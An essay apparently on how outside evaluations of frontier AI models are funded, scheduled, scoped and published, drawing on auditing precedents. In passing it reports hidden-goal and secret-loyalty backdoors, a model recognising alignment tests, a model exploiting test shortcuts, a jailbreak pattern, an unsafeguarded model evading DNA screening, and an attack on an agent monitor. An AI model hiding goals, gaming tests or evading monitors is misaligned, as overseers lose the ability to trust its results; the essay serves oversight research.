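The fund would end a developer's control over evaluators' fees but not over access to its models. Evaluators would be in much the same position as METR, which takes no fees but still depends on developers for access. The fund would protect evaluators much better if its members also promised to give access to any evaluator the fund sent.

A fund could even increase the pressure on evaluators. An evaluator that offends one developer today may still find work with the others, but one that offends a common fund could lose its income from the whole industry. This risk would depend largely on who sat on the fund's board. Under the plan, the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, would convene the founding members and provide the first money. The independent administrator and a role for civil society are meant to limit the developers' influence, but members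 of a voluntary fund could still threaten to stop contributing. A compulsory levy would remove that threat, and Brundage and colleagues think that even a small one could pay for a substantial expansion of AI auditing.

The plan would also rotate evaluators after a set period so that none grew too close to one company. Gujarat's experience suggests that rotation does little by itself. The state already had its three-year limit when auditors were falsifying more than a quarter of their readings, and a factory that had to replace a lenient auditor could hire another lenient one. Rotation makes more sense when the fund chooses the replacement.

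### Assignment by a regulator

A regulator that could assign evaluators would come closest to the Gujarat terms. It could keep a list of qualified organisations, exclude any with ties to the developer, and choose at random from those competent to do the work. The developer could still pay, as long as the regulator set the fee and the developer could not withhold it.

Even a very short list of qualified evaluators would help. If only two organisations could test a model's knowledge of biology, choosing between them at random would still stop the developer from picking the more lenient one. If only one were qualified, random selection would be impossible, but the developer would still lose the power to dismiss it for a frank report.

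The regulator could also pay a second evaluator to repeat a sample of the tests. In the invented case, repeating a fifth of a $1 million evaluation might cost around $200,000, or 1% of what the developer loses from one business day of delay. Scheduling the repeat tests would be harder than funding them, because they would have to finish before the release date to be of much use in the decision.

Assigned evaluators have less reason to improve because their work is guaranteed, and a regulator may be slow to notice that their methods are out of date. If the regulator sets the fee too low, evaluators will cut corners, as Gujarat's auditors seem to have done when factories paid too little. A badly written mandate can also waste an independent evaluator's work. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, by the Washington civil liberties group CDT, cites a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI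 hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

### Government institutes and their conflicts

A government can employ its own evaluators instead of hiring outside ones. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, and that its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had substantially fewer resources. Neither depends on developers' fees, and both can draw on secret intelligence about who might misuse a model, which few private evaluators could obtain.

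Public money does not guarantee, however, that evaluators will get access to models or that the public will learn the results. CAISI works through voluntary agreements with developers (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*), so an American company that dislikes its findings could refuse further tests. Brundage and colleagues describe reporting by government evaluators as uncommon and limited, with the British institute publishing more than most.

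Governments also have interests in what the models do. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, are concerned about models with secret loyalties, trained to advance one party's interests without users knowing. Officials increasingly use AI to research policy, draft memos and analyse intelligence, so the president's staff could benefit from a model that secretly favoured them. Yet the American agencies best placed to look for such a loyalty are in the executive branch and ultimately answer to the president.

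The executive branch can also put pressure on developers. In 2025, the Pentagon signed agreements with four AI companies, each worth up to $200 million. The Commerce Department controls export licences for the chips that developers need, and other agencies can bring competition cases against them. Dillingham and colleagues add that officials would not have to make explicit threats, because a company hoping for a contract might guess what they wanted and supply it.

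Ordinary testing might miss the result. Dillingham and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked several teams to find it. Teams that could examine the training data and the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) succeeded, but a team that could only ask the model questions failed. A developer is unlikely to give many outsiders that access, and if government testers alone had it, nobody could check their work.

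Dillingham and colleagues offer no example of a government planting a loyalty in an AI model. Their nearest precedent is the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies over posts that it considered misinformation. An appeals court found that pressure unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court reversed the ruling without deciding whether the conduct was lawful. The conflict of interest also affects only some findings, because an agency that might overlook loyalty to its own leaders still has good reason to check for a foreign backdoor and to test whether the model would help users with weapons.

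A more ordinary conflict, between a government's evaluation work and its ambitions in AI, may matter more often. According to Hatheway, the American government's stated aim is "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" in AI. Staff at a government institute may find it awkward to report findings that would delay a leading American model, even if nobody tells them to stay quiet.

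Dillingham and colleagues want Congress to set up its own technical team to test the models that government offices use. The team would report its findings to Congress and, where possible, to the public. This would help most when Congress and the president disagreed, and less when one party controlled both. Until that team exists, they want outside researchers to test the commercial models that officials and the public both use. Testing by institutes in several countries would also give some protection, since a British evaluator has no obvious reason to hide an American official's secret influence.

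### Payment by customers

Large companies that buy AI models might insist on an audit before signing a contract. Miles Brundage, AVERI's founder, told Fortune (2026) that such buyers may want assurance that a model works as promised and carries no hidden risks. But if the developer chooses the auditor and passes the report to its customers, the auditor still has a reason to please the developer. To change that incentive, the customers would have to hire the auditor themselves.

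Research on credit ratings gives some idea of how much it could matter who pays the evaluator. Most rating agencies charge the company whose debt they rate, but some charge the investors who use the ratings. Strobl and Xia (2011), cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared ratings of the same companies by one agency of each kind. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by the rated company plausibly had more business at stake, as one would expect if the money influenced the ratings. However, the study did not assign payment at random, and two agencies can differ in many other ways.

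Customers have trouble organising such payments because each would rather let the others pay, even if 1,000 of them could split the cost of a $1 million evaluation for $1,000 each. A large buyer, such as a government department or a group of hospitals, could avoid this problem by commissioning the evaluation alone. But it would have good reason to keep the report from competitors that had paid nothing, and the public might never see it.

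Customers also care most about harm to themselves. A bank will pay to learn whether a model leaks its data or makes mistakes with its accounts, but it has much less reason to pay for a study of whether the model could help a stranger make a biological weapon. And most customers get access to a model only after its release, too late to influence the release decision.

### Licensed verification organisations

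American legislators have shown the most interest in an arrangement that still lets the developer choose and pay the evaluator. Gillian Hadfield, a scholar at Johns Hopkins University, calls it a regulatory market. The government decides what safety outcomes it wants and licenses private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to check developers against them. These bodies compete for developers' business and can lose their licence if they fail to secure the outcomes. California adopted standards for verification organisations in September 2026, Jefferson Public Radio reported.

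Supporters argue that legislators know far less about AI than the companies do, and that a detailed rule can be out of date before it takes effect. They say private verifiers would stay closer to the technology, and competition would push them to improve their methods. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* also stresses that the builder, the tester and the standard-setter would be three separate organisations. In Fathom's version, developers join voluntarily and in return get a trusted signal of safety and more certainty about their legal position.

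Competition pushes verifiers to provide what the paying customer wants, and a developer in a hurry to release may want a fast, lenient verifier more than a careful one. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl argues that the threat of losing a licence cannot outweigh this incentive to be lenient, because the penalty for bad work may take a decade to arrive while a disappointed client can leave at once. He also argues that the proposal by Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic would let a private regulator impose meaningful penalties on a developer and still keep it as a client. Fathom's proposal would not, so a verifier's main sanction would be to refuse certification and lose the income.

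Evidence from Gujarat supports the critics, because its old system was close to a market of licensed verifiers. The state certified the auditors and could revoke their certification, the factories chose among them, and competition drove the price below the cost of honest work. In a separate paper, however, Duflo and her co-authors found signs that Gujarat's more accurate auditors could charge more. A good reputation therefore had some value even there, though plainly not enough to keep most auditors honest.

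The government could license several verifiers, let them develop competing methods, and assign one to each developer instead of letting developers choose. Verifiers would then compete for the licensing body's approval. This would keep most of the expertise that supporters want while removing the incentive to be lenient. Developers would probably find a voluntary scheme less attractive if they couldn't choose their verifier, and some might stay out.

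### Insurers as payers

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law & AI, proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. Developers would have to buy cover for the harm their models might do. A hired verifier that misses a hazard may lose some reputation, but an insurer may have to pay the victims, so it has a reason to choose a demanding evaluator and read the report closely.

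An insurer may even want more safety than its customers do. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a fire-resistant house, which also protects the houses next door. The owner gets no reward for protecting the neighbours, but an insurer covering most of the neighbourhood saves money on all of them. By the same logic, an insurer of several AI developers could profit from paying for better tests that all of them would use. Brundage and colleagues call insurers "natural principals for auditing services", but do not recommend the model. Two of their co-authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, an AI insurance business that also helps to fund AVERI, so the idea has both commercial and academic support.

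The argument works best for losses that an insurer can afford. Repairing the hazard that the invented evaluator reports on day 28 would cost the developer $260 million in delay. Suppose that releasing the model unrepaired carries a 1% chance of a disaster causing $100 billion of harm, and that the policy covers $2 billion. The total expected harm is $1 billion, so delay is better for society. But the insurer's expected loss is only 1% of $2 billion, or $20 million. If the insurer adds that sum to the premium, the developer still saves $240 million by releasing the model, unless it fears for its own assets. The policy would have to cover $26 billion for the extra premium to match the cost of waiting.

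Refusing to cover a model until the developer repairs it would be more effective than charging for cover, because the refusal can stop the release where the law requires insurance. A rival insurer could still allow the release, though, by accepting a $20 million expected loss in return for a slightly larger premium. The law would also have to prevent developers from buying cover from insurers they own, since developers would then be choosing the evaluator again.

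Insurers also lack the records they normally use to calculate premiums. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the think tank CSIS, says that data on how often AI causes losses, and how large they are, are missing. It describes a wave of standard clauses that exclude AI from insurance policies, and recommends a national database of AI incidents to help insurers set prices. The lack of data gives an insurer more reason to commission evaluations, because it has little other evidence of the risk. But without a record of losses, it cannot easily tell which evaluators' warnings come true, so it may choose evaluators by reputation or price, much as a developer would.

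Insurance and inspection have developed together before. A fatal boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865 led more than 20 entrepreneurs to found an association that both inspected and insured steam boilers, according to Tech Policy Press. A boiler explosion does most of its damage in one place and does not make other boilers explode, but a flaw in a popular AI model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. An insurer cannot spread that risk by signing up more users of the same model.

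CSIS suggests that the federal government prepare to cover catastrophic losses that private insurers cannot absorb, as American law provides for nuclear accidents. This would make insurance easier to buy, but insurers would have less reason to look for the worst hazards, because taxpayers would bear most of the cost. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds as another source of capital. Investors would put up money in advance and receive regular payments from the developer, but would lose some or all of their money if a defined AI disaster occurred. Unlike taxpayers, they could demand an independent evaluation before investing. However, the bond would cover only a fixed sum, so investors would have no financial reason to consider harm beyond that amount.

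## Access, time and scope: what the agreement has to guarantee

Even an evaluator chosen by a regulator and paid by an insurer could miss a hazard if the developer supplied the wrong version of the model, or supplied the right one too late. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that clear access rights make it harder for a developer to restrict a review once it has begun, or to stop evaluators from following up a worrying result. The parties cannot foresee everything an evaluator will need, so the agreement should also specify how the evaluator can ask for more.

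Existing standards leave most of the detail to the contract. AEF-1 requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that neither document describes concretely when an evaluator needs each kind of access.

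### Which version of the model

Developers may keep changing a model until shortly before release, so the agreement first has to identify the version under test. SecureBio asks for versions as close as possible to the one users will get, with the same tools, reasoning settings and safeguards. It received several checkpoints (versions saved at different points in development) of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to selected organisations in June 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives results for a checkpoint that "was stated to be the representative launch candidate". This wording suggests that SecureBio had to rely on OpenAI to say which version would ship.

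An agreement could improve on this with little effort by requiring the developer to label each version with a cryptographic hash and confirm in writing at release whether the hash is still the same. A hash is a short code computed from the model's files that changes if the files change. Outsiders without the files could not check it, but a false confirmation would be a clear breach of contract. The hash would not cover the software around the model, such as standing instructions, tools and filters, so the developer would have to list those separately.

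Early access gives an evaluator more time but a less finished model. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change significantly during the 20 business days before release. The parties can reduce this problem by running the main tests on an early version and repeating a few of them on the final candidate.

### Versions without safeguards

For SecureBio's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI turned off the filters that block hazardous biology queries and supplied a "railfree" version, without the tendency to refuse that models normally learn in training. One task was to design genetic sequences that would get past the screening tools of companies that sell synthetic DNA. The launch candidate refused, but the railfree version found a known, though inconvenient, way past one commercial screening program on the large majority of attempts. With only the launch candidate, SecureBio would have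 recorded a refusal and learned little about what the model could do for someone who had defeated its safeguards.

Evaluators need the safeguarded version as well. When SecureBio gave GPT-5.6 Sol a set of high-risk biology prompts, the model refused 66% of them, while the best performers on this test refuse over 90%. SecureBio ran the test after the limited release, so the results could not affect that decision, but they may have come in time for a decision on wider release.

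Some methods require more than black-box access, which lets evaluators only send prompts and read answers. Grey-box access also lets them do things such as fine-tune the model or see the probability it assigns to each possible next word. White-box access lets them inspect the calculations inside the model. Charnock and colleagues explain that fine-tuning can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss, and that seeing the probabilities lets evaluators get a stable estimate from fewer attempts.

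Deeper access also carries more risk for the developer, because researchers have worked out details of a model's size and architecture from such probabilities. Charnock and colleagues consider these risks manageable, since an evaluator can work through a controlled interface while the model's weights stay on the developer's servers. In January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. That may soon change. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed an agreement in November for the company Goodfire to analyse the internals of its models.

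Draft EU rules would give the European Commission access to model weights, the infrastructure a model runs on, and everything available to a developer's own employees, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Few developers would agree to that much access in a voluntary contract, but the drafter can still list what the developer's own testers use and ask for a reason wherever the outside evaluator gets less.

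### Reasoning traces

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and reading these traces can change how an evaluator interprets a result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 grounds to think that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, so there was little sign that it was underperforming on purpose. But in 52% of these samples, its traces contained moderate or stronger signs that it recognised its alignment was being tested, compared with none in the comparison samples. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have been too reassured by them.

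Records of complete runs can also show that a score is too high. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person roughly 13 hours. Its staff reviewed the runs and found that the model had sometimes exploited shortcuts in the tests. Excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about six hours. The agreement should therefore promise the evaluator the raw records, not a summary by the developer, and let it keep them until it has finished its report.

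### Usage limits and computing budget

An evaluator with access to the right model can still underestimate its capabilities by giving it too small a token budget. When UK AISI raised the budget for its hacking exercises from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving at the highest budget. OpenAI's playbook recommends describing such a score as performance under a given budget, not as the most the model can do.

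Limits on the number of attempts matter most for rare successes. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of seeing at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose the model in the invented case completes a dangerous task in 1% of attempts, and its developer allows 15 attempts a day. In 20 days the evaluator makes 300 attempts and has a 95% chance of seeing the model succeed at least once. In 10 days the chance is 78%, and in four days it is 45%.

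OpenAI notes that a low success rate can matter in practice if an attacker has the resources to keep trying, so even a 1% rate may not be harmless. The agreement should reserve a stated number of tokens and attempts for the evaluator. It should also specify how many requests the evaluator can send at once, because a low daily limit could prevent the evaluator from using the full allocation in time.

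### Who decides how to test

Much of OpenAI's playbook concerns the harness, the software that connects a model to its task by supplying prompts, tools, memory and rules for retrying failed steps. GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when its harness used compaction, which preserves the important parts of earlier work as a run gets longer. Evaluators testing it without compaction would have underestimated it. OpenAI therefore gives evaluators guidance on getting a model's best performance. It also asks those who test capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own coding tool, as "a common floor".

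This gives the company under evaluation a say in the test, but in tests of dangerous capabilities the advice tends to produce higher, more worrying scores, so it is unlikely to hide a hazard. Leicht's point that developers can use alarming results as publicity still applies. A floor also leaves evaluators free to try other harnesses. SecureBio reports that OpenAI made suggestions for GPT-5.6 Sol while SecureBio kept control of the method. The harness may make little difference to some tests. On a test of niche biological knowledge, the model scored about 68% both with and without Codex.

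Tests of safeguards give more reason to worry. The playbook recommends matching the test to a particular kind of attacker with a defined budget, and warns that too large a budget could overstate how likely or severe a problem is. This is sensible, but a developer that gets to decide how skilled and well funded the attacker is could dismiss a successful attack as unrealistic. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5, its experts found a single attack pattern that worked on all the malicious hacking queries OpenAI had provided, and they used Codex to build a tool that applied it automatically. That tool might not have counted if the attacker had been defined more narrowly.

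*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) treats choosing the harms, tasks, measures and scoring as power over an evaluation. A fair clause would leave those choices with the evaluator. The developer could give written guidance and ask for a baseline run, and the evaluator would either do the run or explain in its report why it had not. The evaluator would also publish the results from its own set-up alongside the baseline, to show how much the developer's advice changed the score.

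If a baseline is required, the agreement should allow extra time for it, because one day spent on it would take up a quarter of a four-day evaluation. Evaluators also cannot tell from runs in Codex alone whether OpenAI's model is more dangerous than a competitor's model that ran in a different tool. The playbook says that such comparisons need a shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses. It does not settle how outsiders should test for misaligned behaviour.

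### Documents, staff and answers

According to Charnock and colleagues, AEF-1 recommends that evaluators receive a model's standing instructions, information about its training, the developer's own test results and a list of known vulnerabilities, where relevant. These documents save time because an evaluator that knows which attacks the developer has already tried can try others, and one that has seen the developer's results can ask why its own are lower.

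Some developers prefer to give an attestation, a formal statement that something is true, without sharing the evidence. For METR's evaluation of GPT-5, OpenAI attested that METR's findings did not contradict its own internal results. This was more useful than no statement, but METR could not see how close the two sets of results were. An attestation is most useful when the evaluator may report that it asked for one and did not receive it. Apollo Research's November 2026 agreement with OpenAI gives it this right, and Apollo's reports will also list the questions it could not assess.

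Evaluators also need to speak to staff, who may be reluctant to talk openly in front of a manager. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with their employees and disclose the limits they place on access, as Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported in October 2026. Anthropic has at least named its exclusions. Even METR, which has standing access close to an employee's, cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. An evaluator that knows the exclusions before it signs can decide whether it could reach a conclusion without that material.

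Evaluators will have questions every day during testing, and someone at the developer has to answer them. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing a dedicated liaison, as companies in other industries do for outside assessments. The liaison needs enough authority to get replies from engineers who are busy with a launch. It seems reasonable to require answers to ordinary questions within one business day, and to extend testing by a day for each day that a late answer holds up the work. Without these terms, a developer could use up half of a four-day evaluation by taking two days to repair a broken login.

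### Later changes and the right to retest

A report on a model can go out of date before anyone reads it if the developer changes the model. As the first section described, METR never had the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released. The agreement should at least require the developer to tell the evaluator about such changes. Developers make too many small changes to announce them all, so the parties need a list of the changes that require notice. It should include new training, new tools, a longer input limit and weaker filters, because each can alter what the model does or what users can do with it.

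Notice of a change is of limited use if the evaluator has no right to test again. The evaluator could keep a short set of tests that takes a day to run and repeat it after every listed change. If the results moved by more than an agreed margin, the evaluator would get time to repeat the affected parts of the full evaluation. This would spare the developer a full evaluation after every change.

A retest after a repair should include tasks the developer has not seen, since the developer may have fixed only the examples in the evaluator's report. A model that refuses every prompt in the report but answers similar new ones still has the hazard. For a related reason, SecureBio keeps some of its tasks private and compares a model's performance on these with its performance on the others. It also reports overall statistics so that developers cannot optimise for particular tasks.

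The developer should also preserve the tested version for an agreed period, perhaps a year, so that another team can check a disputed result. Charnock and colleagues note that replication depends on continued access to the same model after newer ones replace it.

### How much time evaluators get

Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators given one to three weeks can usually find only obvious vulnerabilities. They can run existing tests and try familiar attacks, but they rarely have time to design new methods or repeat tests that failed. AEF-1 states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, and the EU's code calls the same minimum appropriate for most model evaluations.

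Evaluators can get much less time than the AEF-1 figure. According to SecureBio's disclosure on GPT-6 Astra, which NPR reported, OpenAI agreed to five business days, a quarter of that figure. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment, then received only four business days, or six calendar days including a weekend.

Other evaluators seem to face similar conditions. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outsiders often get 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its public release. If he meant calendar days, that is at most 10 business days. Outside evaluators had one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues found no frontier developer that appeared to have given outsiders more than 20 business days.

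Some later projects have lasted longer. In October 2026, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. Apollo Research's November agreement with OpenAI provides for a team of six over four months. Neither project was tied to a particular model's launch. Developers may find it easier to give evaluators more time when no release date is at stake, but evaluators then do their most thorough work on projects that are separate from release decisions.

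The idea of a guaranteed minimum time for testing before release is some years old. *Required evaluations*, from the US government agency NTIA, quotes AI researcher Toby Shevlane's suggestion that industry standards or regulation could set one. Until they do, the contract has to. The twenty-day minimum need not apply to everything, since a small update to a familiar model may take less time, but the parties should agree on the exceptions before they are under pressure to launch.

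### When the model arrives late

The number of days in an agreement means little if the developer can deliver the model late and still release it on the planned date. In the invented case, the 30 business days before release are split into 20 for testing, 5 for the developer to review the draft report, and 5 for repair and retesting. If the model arrives 10 business days late and the release date doesn't move, only 20 days remain for all of this work.

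| | Model on time | 10 days late, release date fixed | 10 days late, clock starts at delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Days 1–20 | Days 11–20 | Days 11–30 |
| Developer's review | Days 21–25 | Days 21–25 | Days 31–35 |
| Repair and retest | Days 26–30 | Days 26–30 | Days 36–40 |
| Release | End of day 30 | End of day 30 | End of day 40 |

If the release date is fixed, late delivery halves the evaluator's testing time, while the developer loses nothing. If the testing period instead starts at delivery, the evaluator keeps its 20 days and the release is delayed by two weeks, which costs the developer $200 million. This gives the developer a strong reason to deliver on time. It is also fairer, because the evaluator doesn't control when the model is ready.

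Some hazards will need more than five days of repair. The hazard in the first section took 15 days to repair and retest, so the evaluator would have to report it by day 15 to keep the original release date. If the model arrives late and the date is fixed, day 15 is only the fifth day of testing. Evaluators should therefore report a serious hazard as soon as they confirm it, so that repairs can begin while the other tests continue.

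If the evaluation period starts at delivery, a developer could cut into the testing time by handing over an unfinished model. The agreement can therefore count the model as delivered only when the evaluator has a working version, the promised documents and its full computing budget. If something breaks later, the agreement can pause the period until the developer fixes it. Ordinary software contracts contain similar terms. Under one from fileAI, a delay by the customer extends all later milestones by the same number of business days. Delays that the evaluator causes should not extend the period, because the evaluator could then hold up a release by working slowly.

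A developer facing a loss of $200 million may refuse such a clause, or refuse evaluation altogether. The parties could compromise by capping the extension at, say, five days and letting the evaluator drop its least important tests. Even with an extension, the developer can launch on day 30 while testing is still under way, unless the agreement contains a release condition.

### Reporting what the evaluator could not do

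SecureBio states in its public reports when it had too little access and how this is likely to have affected its judgement of the risk. Financial auditors have more precise rules for the same problem, mainly ISA 705, an international auditing standard, and AS 3105, its counterpart from the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board.

An auditor who cannot get enough evidence has to judge how much of the company's accounts the gap could affect. If it might hide errors that matter to readers, but only in a limited part of the accounts, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, meaning that the accounts are sound except for the possible effects of the gap. If such errors could run through the accounts as a whole, the auditor issues a disclaimer of opinion, which gives no conclusion. If there is enough evidence to show that the accounts are seriously wrong, the auditor gives an adverse opinion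 instead.

AI evaluators could adopt the same distinction. Suppose the evaluator in the invented case has agreed to assess two claims: that the model gives no substantial help with biological weapons, and that its safeguards withstand skilled attackers. It has 10 days instead of 20, which is enough to complete the capability tests but not to try attacks that take several days. A qualified conclusion might read: "We found no evidence of substantial help with biological weapons. We cannot say whether the safeguards withstand prolonged attacks, because the model arrived 10 business days late."

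If the same evaluator had only four days, with the filters on and no access to reasoning traces, it should disclaim: "We had too little access to reach a conclusion on either claim. Readers should not treat the tests we completed as evidence that the model is safe."

The evaluator can make this judgement more easily if the agreement lists each claim at the start, and the access needed to assess it. AI evaluation has no accepted equivalent of a company's accounts to show what a complete evaluation would cover. Without a list, a developer and an evaluator could argue for days about whether a missing test mattered.

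Limited testing time weakens a finding of no problems much more than it weakens a finding of a hazard. If an evaluator breaks a safeguard on the third day, another 17 days of testing would not change that finding. The evaluator should report the hazard without qualification and include the caveat about limited time only in its other conclusions.

Under the auditing standards, a restriction is also more serious when the client imposed it. AS 3105 says auditors should ordinarily disclaim an opinion if the client has significantly limited their work. ISA 705 requires them first to ask managers to lift the restriction and, if the managers refuse, to raise it with the people who oversee the company, usually the board. An engagement agreement could similarly let the evaluator appeal to the board if the launch team refuses, since a director might grant the missing days more readily than an engineer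 whose job is to ship the model.

The American audit standard AS 3105 has a rule that would suit AI evaluation less well. Auditors who disclaim an opinion are not supposed to list the procedures they performed, because the list might distract readers from the disclaimer. An AI evaluator's partial results may contain the only outside warning about a model, so the evaluator should publish them, with the disclaimer at the top.

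Evaluators can also avoid a qualified conclusion by narrowing the evaluation's scope. An evaluator with four days might promise only to run three standard tests, finish all three and report no limitations. SecureBio was open about reducing its scope for Astra, but a less careful evaluator could leave readers thinking it had done everything it considered necessary. The report should therefore describe both the evaluation the evaluator originally proposed and the one it carried out.

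## Confidentiality, the developer's review and the right to publish

An evaluator can tell readers what it could not test only if the engagement agreement lets it publish. Agreements for testing unreleased models normally contain a confidentiality clause, and many let the developer review the report before publication. There are good reasons for both terms, but a developer can also use either to keep an unwelcome result from the public.

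### What a confidentiality clause protects

An evaluator with deep access learns commercially sensitive information. Anthropic removed several such details, including how it filters training data and how its models differ between generations, from the public version of a 2025 report on whether its Claude models might sabotage people's work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), based on the full text, agreed that publishing the details would plausibly help Anthropic's competitors.

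Security is another legitimate concern, because an evaluator with access to unreleased models is a target. In a security update, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its paid access to public models in March and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. A developer therefore has good reason to put security duties in the contract. Under the precautions that METR (2026) described in February, each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers on that evaluation can see the model's output.

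Some results include details that would be dangerous to publish. When SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol could get genetic sequences past a commercial screening program, SecureBio could report the finding without explaining how to repeat it.

A finding that should be published often includes details that should stay secret. Suppose the evaluator in the invented case discovers that a safeguard fails when a user splits a forbidden request across three languages. The method should stay secret until the developer repairs the safeguard, but the public needs to know that the safeguard failed. A confidentiality clause that covers everything the evaluator learns during its work would keep both secret.

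Confidentiality also affects what evaluators say outside their reports. In its policy, METR tells staff not to comment on AI companies on the basis of non-public information, and warns that even confirming that METR lacks access to something can reveal information. METR set these rules itself, and they are sensible for an organisation that holds the secrets of several competitors. But the outsiders who know most about unreleased models can therefore say little about them in public debate, so almost everything they can tell the public has to go in the formal report.

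Technical measures can reduce the secrets the two sides have to share. MINT's newsletter *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by the auditing think tank AVERI. Both sides approved the code, and then the encrypted questions and model weights went into a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer system that shields its contents from the people who run it. The weights and questions stayed confidential, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade its run. This method suits a fixed set of questions, but it would not help an evaluator who needs to interview staff or read internal documents. It also does not settle who may publish the score.

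### Correcting, redacting, delaying and forbidding

A contract that gives the developer a right to "review" a report may give it any of four powers, and it should say which.

The first purpose of the developer's review is to correct facts. If an evaluator writes that a filter was off when it was on, everyone benefits from catching the mistake before publication. The evaluator should decide whether to accept a correction, because otherwise the developer could use the review to change a conclusion it disliked.

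A developer with the power to redact can remove secrets from a report but can't stop its publication. How much harm redaction can do depends on what counts as a secret and on whether readers can see that something is missing.

A contract can reasonably let the developer delay publication for a few days while it checks the draft, and sometimes for longer while it repairs a safeguard. But if the contract sets no deadline, the developer can delay the report until people have lost interest in the model.

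A veto over publication gives the developer the most control. It can change a report even if the developer never uses it, because the evaluator may write a milder report that it expects the developer to approve instead of a frank one that might never be published. Outsiders could not tell this milder report from one by an evaluator that had found little to worry about.

A short delay for corrections and narrow redactions can meet every legitimate need described above. It is hard to think of a trade secret that the developer could protect only by suppressing the whole report, including the statement that an evaluation took place.

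### The wording OpenAI published

Outsiders rarely see these terms, but OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes illustrative excerpts from its agreements for testing before release. The excerpts apparently come from more than one contract, since one calls the evaluator a "Supplier" and another refers to a "Researcher".

The supplier wording lets the evaluator use its work for research, education and academic publication on three conditions. The use must be non-commercial, it must not disclose OpenAI's confidential information without prior written permission, and the evaluator must submit the work to OpenAI for "review and approval in writing" before any publication or disclosure.

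The second condition is very broad because the definition of confidential information includes unreleased models and everything they produce, the evaluator's own work product, and the terms of the agreement. That covers almost everything in a report on an unreleased model, so the evaluator needs permission to disclose its results and separate approval to publish them. Without permission, it also may not tell readers what the contract allowed OpenAI to remove.

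OpenAI explains that it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Those purposes are acceptable, but its published wording neither limits approval to them nor sets a deadline for a response. Read literally, the wording gives OpenAI all four powers, since it can forbid a report by refusing approval and delay one by leaving a request unanswered. OpenAI points to reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular that appeared after its review, so it does approve some outside work. But those reports cannot show how many others it refused, or what evaluators left out to obtain approval.

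Releasing a model only partly loosens these restrictions. Under the researcher wording, an evaluator can publish non-commercial research without approval only if the results come from the version that OpenAI has made generally available. Yet evaluators learn some of the most useful things from versions that are never released to the public, such as the "railfree" GPT-5.6 Sol that SecureBio tested. A release to selected organisations, which is how GPT-5.6 Sol first appeared, may not count as general availability either.

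The researcher wording also ends the duty of confidentiality two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, which stay protected as long as they remain secret. Two years is a long time in this field. METR published its evaluation of GPT-4o in August 2024 and its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol less than two years later, in June 2026, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. By the time an evaluator could publish a suppressed finding, few people might still be using the model.

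Finally, the evaluator may disclose what a law or court order requires if it tries to limit the disclosure and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings. The excerpts contain no exception that would let the evaluator voluntarily warn a government when it believes people are in danger.

OpenAI made this criticism possible by publishing the wording, even though its clause treats that wording as confidential. An evaluator negotiating with another company can now compare draft terms with a real example.

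### SecureBio's narrower rule

The practices that SecureBio has adopted give a developer much less control. They expand on AEF-1, the evaluators' own voluntary standard. According to SecureBio, the standard's requirements include analytic autonomy and the protection of sensitive information. SecureBio meets these two requirements by keeping control of the analysis and the writing, and by showing the developer each report in advance to identify any confidential business information.

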